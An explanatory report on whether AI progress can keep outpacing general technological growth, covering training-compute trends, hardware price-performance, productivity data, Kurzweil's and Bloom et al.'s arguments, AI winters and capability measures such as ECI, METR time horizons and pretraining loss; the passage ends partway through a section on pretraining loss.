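# Whether AI Progress Can Keep Its Pace Independently of Technological Growth in General

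## The question and the terms it uses

Few technologies have matched the pace at which artificial intelligence (AI) has improved since the early 2010s, but AI also depends on other technologies. AI developers buy chips that the semiconductor industry took decades to learn how to make, run them on electricity from ordinary power grids, and need ever larger sums of money from an economy that grows by a few percent a year. To guess what AI will be able to do in five or ten years, it helps to know how long it can keep improving faster than other technologies and how much its pace depends on theirs.

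This report asks whether AI progress could slow while other technology keeps improving at its usual rate, and whether AI progress could stay fast while other technology improves only at that rate. The two questions can have different answers. A shortage of something only AI needs, such as training text, would matter mostly to the first question. The second depends more on how much AI needs from other industries, above all cheaper and more plentiful chips.

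Single technologies have stalled before. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, presents four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. In one, progress stops. The historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then leveled off at 500 knots because of practical limits. In another, progress only slows, and the parallel is the discovery of antibiotics, which had a golden era from the 1940s to the 1960s, until researchers had found the easy ones. Plenty of other technology kept improving in both cases. In the other two scenarios, AI keeps its pace or accelerates. The OECD's analysis treats all four as plausible.

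### How developers make a model

Most of what people now call AI progress is progress in general-purpose models, programs that can each hold a conversation, write software and work through a mathematics problem. Such a model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights determine what the network does with its input. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It compares the model's output on an example with the output it should have given, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

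In the first stage, pretraining, developers gather text, images and other material from the internet, filter out duplicates and harmful content, and train the model on billions or trillions of examples. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of a text. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The result is a base model, which has broad information but no particular skill as an assistant.

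Developers then refine the model. They may train it further on a smaller set of examples from one field, such as radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training algorithm rewards the good ones and penalizes the bad ones. Sometimes the reward reflects what human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the final answer or run the code, which is cheaper than paying human raters.

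Computation also matters when somebody uses the finished model, which is called inference. A reasoning system writes out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answers, and a longer chain takes more computation. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, a model named s1 did substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when the researchers allowed it more computation per answer. For most of the past decade, advances came largely from bigger training runs, but by early 2026 an increasing share came from the refining stage and from computation during inference.

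All these stages depend on three inputs: compute, algorithms and data. Compute, short for computational resources, means the chips and the software and buildings needed to run them. Algorithms are the methods, broadly defined to include the design of the network and the training procedure. Data is the material the model trains on, and both its amount and its quality matter. Training datasets have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. One input can substitute for another to some extent. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed its earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute.

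### Compute and effective compute

The unit of computation is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. *Training compute* is the number of FLOP that go into training a model. (FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is something else, the speed of a chip.)

Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over 72 days, according to Epoch AI. Most of the numbers in this field come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centers. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision Meta used, so the whole cluster would have done about 10²⁶ operations in that time at full speed, and it actually did roughly 40% of that.

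Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which draws on Epoch AI's database, explains how researchers estimate it. If they know the size of the model and of its dataset, they calculate the number of operations. Otherwise, they work from the hardware and the training time. If they know little about those either, they may infer the compute from the model's test scores. The margin of error is a factor of 3 in either direction for estimates they call confident, 10 for likely ones and about 31 for speculative ones. The highest estimate Our World in Data reported in December 2026 was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026. About half of the notable models have no figure, and many of those are the newest leading models.

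Training compute covers pretraining and the later refinement of one model. It excludes *experimental compute*, the computing power researchers use to test ideas, even though AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development, as Bengio and colleagues note.

*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. If a new method matches last year's performance with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. A cleaner or better-chosen dataset also raises efficiency, because each operation improves performance more.

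*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later it trains another with 4 times as much compute, using methods that are 3 times as efficient. The new model should perform like one trained with 12 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the old methods, so effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. If both rates hold for another year, it will have grown by a factor of 144 over the two years. This calculation assumes that the better methods multiply efficiency by the same factor at every scale of training, which may not be true. Estimates of the efficiency factor also vary. Bengio and colleagues cite a range of 2 to 6 times a year, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* arrives at about 6.

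### How fast other technology improves

The *wider technological trend* is the long-run rate at which technology as a whole improves. No measure of it is perfect, but economists usually use *total factor productivity*, which is an index of businesses' inflation-adjusted output divided by an index of the labor and capital used to produce it. It rises when output grows faster than those inputs, which means the economy is getting more out of the same resources.

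The Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual release, *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), reports that in 2025 the output of US private businesses outside farming rose 2.6%, their combined inputs rose 1.7%, and their total factor productivity rose 0.8% (the small mismatch is due to rounding). Total factor productivity grew by an average of 0.9% a year from 1987 to 2025, with the fastest growth from 2000 to 2007, at 1.3%, and the slowest from 2007 to 2019, at 0.6%. These figures are only a rough measure of technological progress. The Bureau notes that they also reflect such things as returns to scale and the movement of resources from one use to another, and they average over industries as different as hairdressing and microchip manufacturing.

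Computing has its own measure of progress, *hardware price-performance*, which is how much computation a dollar buys. Epoch AI calculates it by adding up the rated performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and dividing by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. By that measure, price-performance rose about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). It rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market.

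A comparison over a longer period gives a similar result. Nvidia's 2025 chip, the GB300, costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That is about 37 times as much computation per dollar, which is again growth of nearly 50% a year over the nine years. Both calculations use the speed on the specification sheet, which real workloads seldom reach.

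### The growth rates side by side

Training compute at the frontier, meaning for the largest models of their time, has grown far faster than either yardstick. The usual figure, growth by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, comes from an Epoch AI analysis of models up to May 2024. It found that training compute had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010 for notable models (such as those that set a record or were widely used), 4.2 a year for frontier models after a slowdown around 2018, and 5 a year for the largest language models after mid-2020. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), as of November 5, 2026, puts growth for frontier language models since 2020 at a factor of 5 a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

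Comparing only the record holders suggests slower growth. GPT-3, the largest model at the start of the decade, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. GPT-6 Astra, a little over six years later, is estimated to have taken about 3,100 times as much, which is growth of 3.6 times a year. This may still be consistent with Epoch AI's trend, which follows the five largest models and so is less distorted by one early leader. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra were ten times too low, that error alone would also account for the difference.

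Most of the growth in training computation comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly increase in computation per dollar gives 5.2-fold yearly growth in computation, close to the measured rate. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware.

For comparison, in 2024 Epoch AI selected some of the fastest technological expansions in recent history and used the peak growth rate of each. The table lists these rates with the others, from slowest to fastest.

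| What grows | Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 1.009 | 77 years | 1987–2025 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI |
| Solar power capacity, at its peak rate | 1.5 | 1.7 years | 2001–2010 | Epoch AI |
| Mobile phone adoption, at its peak rate | 2 | 1 year | 1980–1987 | Epoch AI |
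| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 9 months | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Human genome sequencing, at its peak rate | 3.3 | 7 months | 2008–2015 | Epoch AI |
| Training compute, notable models | 4.3 | 5.7 months | since 2010 | Our World in Data |
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5 | 5.2 months | since 2020 | Epoch AI |

At 0.9% a year, American productivity rose by about 40% between 1987 and 2025. Frontier training compute rises by that much in eleven weeks.

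The rows are not all directly comparable, because some measure quantities and others measure ratios. Phones, solar panels, genomes and FLOP are quantities, which can grow quickly just because people spend more on them. Productivity and price-performance are ratios of output to input, which extra spending does not raise by itself. Training compute should therefore be compared with other quantities, such as phones and solar panels. It has still grown faster than they did, and for longer. The periods of peak growth that Epoch AI chose lasted seven to nine years, while training compute for notable models has grown more than fourfold a year for about sixteen years.

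Prices allow a more even comparison. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The full study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), found that this price has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye call this four times faster than the fall in the price of DNA sequencing, six times faster than for computing and 18 times faster than for lithium batteries. If those multiples compare exponential rates, as the multiple for computing suggests, prices fell by a factor of about 1.9 a year for DNA sequencing, 1.5 for computing and 1.15 for batteries.

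## What independence from other technology would mean

The growth rates show that AI has been moving faster than the technologies around it. It is tempting to conclude that AI has become independent of them, but "independent" can mean at least three things here:

- *A different rate*: AI improves faster or slower than the wider technological trend.
- *Separate inputs*: the things AI needs in order to improve do not come from the wider economy.
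- *A lasting gap*: the difference in rates can continue for decades.

The growth figures show only that AI is advancing at a different rate from other technology. Its inputs are not separate from the rest of the economy, because most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending, the money comes from investors and customers, and the chips come from the semiconductor industry. The gap may not last either. If spending on training could grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year for example, while computation per dollar kept rising 1.49-fold a year, training compute would grow by a factor of 1.49 × 1.03, or about 1.53 a year, which is hardly more than the hardware alone provides.

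AI's inputs can be more or less independent of other technology. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) treats computation per joule as roughly the product of four factors: chip efficiency, number format, model design, and the software that keeps the chips busy. AI developers can do much of the work on the last three themselves, but they have to buy the chips and the electricity. Lu also argues that better transistors no longer provide enough improvement, so more has to come from the other factors. That would make AI somewhat less dependent on the chip industry than before. Even so, with a fixed supply of electricity, annual computation could grow only as fast as computation per joule.

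### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, has long argued that AI will improve quickly because it depends on the rest of computing. In this view, computing as a whole grows exponentially and AI goes along with it. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, relies on five main premises:

1. Technology helps to build better technology. Engineers design new computers with the help of existing ones, so knowledge of how to build computers accumulates faster as computers improve.
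2. Success attracts resources. As computing gets cheaper, people spend more on it, which speeds up progress further.
3. New methods replace exhausted ones. Any single method follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau. By Kurzweil's count, computing had already gone through five methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected the shrinking of transistors on flat chips to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.
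4. Physical limits are far away. Matter and energy can support only so much computation, but Kurzweil did not expect anyone to come near that limit in this century.
5. Hardware makes human-level AI possible. Kurzweil put the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much around 2023. Hardware alone would not be enough. Kurzweil thought the best route to the software was to scan the brain and copy its design, though he also expected neural networks that would learn by reading.

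The premises about better tools and growing resources have a simple mathematical form. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. W therefore grows exponentially, with dW/dt = kW for some constant k. Adding N, the amount people spend on computing, makes the equation dW/dt = kNW. The percentage growth rate of W is then kN, which grows exponentially if spending does. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth and saw it in the record of 49 calculators and computers. Their speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

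The premise about hardware has held up fairly well. Kurzweil recalls in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that the neural network pioneer Frank Rosenblatt suggested in 1964 that adding layers would make such networks much more capable. Networks with many layers needed more computing power and data than researchers could afford until the mid-2010s. In this case, AI progress depended on decades of improvement in other technology, including a roughly 2.8 billion-fold rise in computation per dollar between 1969 and 2016.

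Computation per dollar kept growing exponentially, but the acceleration did not continue. The formula Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century data implies a rise of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. In 2024, he put the actual rise since 2005 at about 11,200-fold, a doubling roughly every 16 months. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) also found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s.

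### Steady progress from a growing effort

One possible reason is that each improvement takes more research than the last. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate of around 35% a year stayed roughly constant for almost half a century.

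Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat the growth rate as the product of research effort and research productivity. To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 semiconductor equipment makers and divided the total by the wages of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, which rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since chips were improving no faster than before, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years. The research effort of 1971 at the productivity of 2014 would have produced growth of only about 2% a year.

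The size of the fall in research productivity depends on which research is counted. For the industry as a whole, it ranges from 8-fold, if only the share of each firm's spending that matches its semiconductor patents is counted, to 26-fold on a broad definition. It is about 350-fold if only the research of Intel, or of Intel and its rival AMD, is counted, largely because Intel was still tiny in 1971. Productivity falls in every version, and Bloom and colleagues also found declines of about 5% a year for crop yields and about 10% a year for the average firm in a large sample.

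These figures contradict Kurzweil's model on the effect of growing resources, which both accounts include. In his equation, an 18-fold increase in spending would raise the growth rate 18-fold, but in the semiconductor industry it only kept the growth rate from falling.

Kurzweil could reply that the data cover just one method, flat integrated circuits, and that research gets harder as a method nears its plateau. The economists considered a similar possibility, that research productivity falls within each product line but new lines make up for it. They therefore repeated the calculation for the whole US economy, which includes all the new lines. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity had fallen 41-fold. New inventions did not make up for the decline across the economy, although they may have done more within computing.

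Another objection is that exponential growth is a strange standard. A comment in *Must-Read*, on the website of the Washington research organization Equitable Growth, points out that chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s. Researchers were by then doubling a density about 32 million times as high as in 1970, so it is hardly surprising that more of them were needed. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That question is still the right one for comparing growth rates.

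Their results bear on AI in two ways. The chips that AI developers buy keep improving only because the semiconductor industry keeps adding researchers, so AI depends on the wider economy for this input too. AI research may also follow the same pattern. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity in semiconductors may have dropped so steeply because the research effort grew so fast. If that is right, research productivity in AI should also drop steeply, since the field has expanded so quickly, and AI could keep outpacing other technology only if its research effort kept growing.

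### The AI winters

AI has also at times progressed more slowly than the rest of computing. Histories of the field usually describe two "AI winters", one in the 1970s and another starting in the late 1980s, when funding and confidence collapsed.

The later one followed a boom in expert systems, programs that reason from rules engineers write after interviewing specialists. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history column in the computer science magazine Communications of the ACM, gives the example of XCON, which the manufacturer DEC used to configure its computers. XCON started with 480 rules, and DEC estimated that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few companies could afford. The US military's research agency, DARPA, had also started a large AI program in 1983, assuming that existing methods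 would be ready for wide use once hardware improved. It abandoned the program's main project, a self-driving land vehicle, at the end of 1987.

Hardware improved, and other software flourished. Relational databases came out of similar laboratories and start-ups at about the same time as expert systems, and they became standard in business. DARPA's AI research on speech recognition also went well, but the market for expert systems collapsed because companies could not maintain the skills needed to use them.

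The evidence for the winter of the 1970s is weaker. The mathematician James Lighthill attacked AI research in Britain in a 1973 report, and Congress barred DARPA's predecessor from funding work without a direct military purpose. Yet *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, finds that membership of the main AI interest group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, much faster than membership of its parent society. The cuts seem to have hurt a few prominent laboratories while the field as a whole grew. But membership measures interest, and AI could have attracted more people without making much technical progress.

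Better chips may have done little for AI between 1960 and 1990 because most AI programs didn't run on faster computers. In *ROBOT*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) writes that funding fell during this period while the number of computers in AI research grew, so researchers used cheaper and cheaper machines. He estimates that this canceled out the gains in efficiency and left the typical program with about 1 million instructions per second for thirty years. After 1990 the figure doubled every year and reached several hundred million by 1998. A reply to Moravec on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies objects that many researchers had deliberately avoided problems that needed fast computers and worked on problems limited by how much knowledge their programs contained. Expert systems fit that description, because a faster computer would not have written or maintained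 their rules.

The AI winter of the late 1980s is good evidence that AI can stall while chips keep improving, but its causes may not recur in the same form. AI then depended on a few government sponsors and had little to sell. It also used methods that gained little from more computation, whereas neural networks gain a great deal. Moravec's explanation carries over more easily, because cheaper chips still help AI only if somebody keeps paying for them, and a large enough fall in spending would cancel out the better hardware.

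### Three eras of training compute

The opposite happened after 2010. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected estimates of training compute for 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and found that the growth rate changed around 2010. It also tentatively identified a separate group of very large models from late 2015 onward.

| Period | Systems | Number of systems | Doubling time in months (range) | Growth factor per year |
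|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 (17.0–29.3) | 1.5 |
| 2010–2022 | Regular scale | 72 | 5.7 (4.3–9.0) | 4.3 |
| Late 2015–2022 | Large scale | 16 | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) | 2.3 |

Before 2010, training compute grew about 1.5-fold a year, roughly the pace of Moore's law. The performance per dollar of AI chips has recently improved at about the same rate. So training compute has grown faster since 2010 mainly because developers spent more, not because hardware progress sped up. Growing 4.3-fold a year, it rose more than 10 billion-fold between 2010 and 2026, compared with about 500-fold at the old rate.

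The data before 2010 cover only nineteen systems over 58 years, too few to rule out a long plateau like the one Moravec describes, and these milestone systems may have had far more computing power than ordinary ones. The large-scale era is also uncertain. It began with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and consists of models that used about a hundred times as much compute as others of their time. Sevilla and colleagues chose these models partly by intuition, and they note that the era's slower growth could be noise. Earlier analysts with smaller samples estimated very different doubling times, from 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018 to more than two years between 2018 and 2020.

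Part of the fast growth may have been a one-time catch-up. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that AI experiments from 2010 to 2018 were small compared with the computing power already available. Once developers noticed that larger networks worked better, they could expand quickly with clusters of ordinary GPUs. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, and frontier growth slowed. This would explain how AI could grow faster than the chip industry while still depending on it, by taking a larger share of what the industry already made.

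Still, the slower growth after 2018 was about fourfold a year, far above the hardware trend. In a 2022 report mentioned by Sevilla and colleagues, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser concluded that the growth in training compute was unsustainable and might already be slowing. They had extrapolated from the 3.4-month doubling time, and that pace did end, but growth of four- to fivefold a year has continued into 2026. Training compute has now outpaced the hardware trend for about sixteen years, longer than a brief catch-up would explain, though not long enough to show that the gap can last for decades.

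### Clock speed and airliner speed

Even within the chip industry, one kind of progress slowed sharply while others continued. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor can take per second, rose about 100-fold per decade until 2004 and only about 2-fold per decade afterward, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011).

The reason was heat. A chip's power consumption is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. For years, engineers lowered the voltage whenever they shrank the circuits, which let them raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. By 2004 they could no longer lower the voltage enough to offset a faster clock. From then on, doubling the clock speed would have roughly doubled the power, and an ordinary computer can get rid of only a few hundred watts of heat per chip.

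The number of transistors kept growing, however. Semiconductor Engineering's *a decade at the ceiling* compares two Intel processors from 2004 and 2014. The 2014 processor has only a marginally higher clock speed, but it has about 1.4 billion transistors instead of 125 million and uses less power. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. The National Research Council warned in 2011 that this would help only if programmers learned to divide a program's work among many processors, and that nobody could guarantee they would. Neural network training turned out to divide very well. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips at once. AI thus came to depend on the kind of computing the industry adopted after clock speeds stalled.

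This case gives some support to Kurzweil's idea that new methods replace exhausted ones, but it also counts against the broader claim that every aspect of information technology improves exponentially. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* notes that Kurzweil's 2005 book projected clock speeds well above what chipmakers achieved. Progress in memory also slowed. The capacity of a standard memory chip quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. But computation per dollar kept growing exponentially.

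Passenger aircraft speeds leveled off around 1960. Splitting a calculation among several slow processors can finish it sooner than one fast processor would, but adding planes doesn't shorten a passenger's trip. Faster airliners were possible, since Concorde flew at about twice the speed of sound, but they cost too much to replace ordinary jets.

A limit on one input would therefore stall AI only if developers could not use something else instead. They have already shifted some of their effort from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, much as chipmakers switched to multiple processors. A shortage of electricity would be harder to work around. Clock speed and airspeed are not close precedents for AI, because each is a single physical quantity, while AI capability consists of many skills that may level off at different times. Both cases are also easy to pick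 in hindsight. Transistor counts kept growing exponentially for decades, so a few stalled technologies show that stalls happen but give little idea of how likely one is for AI.

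## How the pace of AI progress is measured

AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers have to construct a scale before they can measure how fast it is improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon are both based on tests of finished models. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before developers refine it. A fourth measure tracks the price of reaching a fixed test score.

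### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years. At first nearly every model fails nearly every question. Later the best models answer nearly all of them correctly, which researchers call saturation. A benchmark that distinguishes between the models of 2023 is usually too easy for those of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score (37 of them, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

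The method is item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different tests. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of unofficial notes, explains, it places models and benchmarks on the same scale and tolerates large gaps in the data. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which is how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The expected score is

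score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores.

If an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 4, both with a slope of 1, a model with a capability of 1 should score 73% on the easy benchmark and 5% on the hard one. At a capability of 2, the scores are 88% and 12%, and at 3 they are 95% and 27%. An old model that took only the easy test and scored 73% must therefore have a capability of 1, and a new model that took only the hard test and scored 27% must have a capability of 3. The two models can be compared without a test in common as long as enough other models took both tests, because those models' results determine how much harder one test is than the other.

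The fit gives only relative positions, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius. Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, it makes no sense to say that a model scoring 165 is 10% better than GPT-5. For scale, the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was about 12 points, which Epoch AI describes as roughly a year's average progress at the frontier.

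Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported a new record of 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

Small differences on the index mean little. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, but the 90% confidence interval for each is about 6 points wide. Adding new results to the fit also changes old scores. Meta's Llama 3-70B scored 119.1 in an edition of the data covering models up to December 2025 and 122.6 in a later one. Few benchmarks are still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI has to keep adding harder ones.

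Developers may also tune their models to the benchmarks, which would raise the index faster than the models' general ability. Combining dozens of benchmarks limits the effect of tuning to any one of them, but it doesn't help much if developers tune to all of them. It also doesn't help much if the benchmarks consist mostly of short questions with definite answers and models improve mainly at those.

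### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task, and a model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports time horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%, based on more than a hundred software tasks.

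Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR runs each model about eight times on every task and records whether it succeeds. It also has people with relevant expertise do the tasks and times them. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. If t is the human time, h the 50% time horizon and b the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

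p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

For a model with a horizon of 8 hours and a steepness of 1, the formula gives a success rate of 50% on 8-hour tasks, 80% on 2-hour tasks and 20% on 32-hour tasks. With this steepness, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model with an 8-hour horizon can't necessarily be trusted with a day's work, and it may finish an 8-hour task in minutes.

When Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their colleagues at METR (2025) introduced the measure, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and that horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

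The human times are a weak point, because paying experts for tasks that take days is expensive. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The upper bound of its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the previous task set. METR also found the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

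These errors affect the level of the time horizon much more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis and allowed for uncertainty in the human times. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so it doesn't change the growth rate. But an error that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong. This could happen, for example, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

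The time horizon also counts every task as a pass or a fail and sets no fixed limit on the computation a model may use. METR has therefore proposed an "expenditure horizon" for problems where progress is gradual, defined as the budget at which human experts and an AI agent would achieve equal results. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimates that human experts need about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents' horizons were between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved no real improvement, while the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did. The result comes from only six runs, and the cost of human work is a rough guess based partly on two interviews.

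Another objection is that most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check. In November 2026, METR added tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

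Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the horizon expected from the benchmarks was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap may come from the method, because Naam inferred the expected horizons from ECI scores and real work includes some unclear or impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of a company's short tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon there. Still, Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026. If that is right, the benchmarks overstate the growth of AI's practical abilities as well as their level.

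### Pretraining loss

Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. A pretrained model gives every possible next token a probability, and *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate", though real tests use far more text. Suppose that after "I" the model gives "really" a probability of 0.2, then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these numbers are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, 1.53, is the loss. Raising e to that power gives the *perplexity*, 4.6, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 4.6 equally likely tokens.

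*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of progress. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards pretraining as the source of the intelligence that other methods harness. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a computer that can predict what comes next in a text can store it in less space. Perplexity also doesn't saturate in the usual sense, since no model predicts every token perfectly, but it has a floor because some of what people write is unpredictable.

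Pachocki published loss figures for 13 OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 onward, measured on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that.

Average loss per token is difficult to compare between companies because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another splits it into 80 tokens with an average loss of 1.25. Both have a total loss of 100, so they predict the passage equally well, even though the second model's average loss is 25% higher. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026)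 mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change in how text is divided into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

A model's measured loss also depends on the test text. OpenAI's held-out set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. A company could also reduce its loss on code by training on more code, without making the model better at anything else. Anthropic tests its models on different data, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. A shared test set would help, but the companies would have to keep it secret from anyone who trains a model, since a model may memorize text it has trained on.

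### The same loss, different capabilities

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki by publishing the company's loss curve and pointing out this limitation, among others. Kaplan reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to train o3 to reason.

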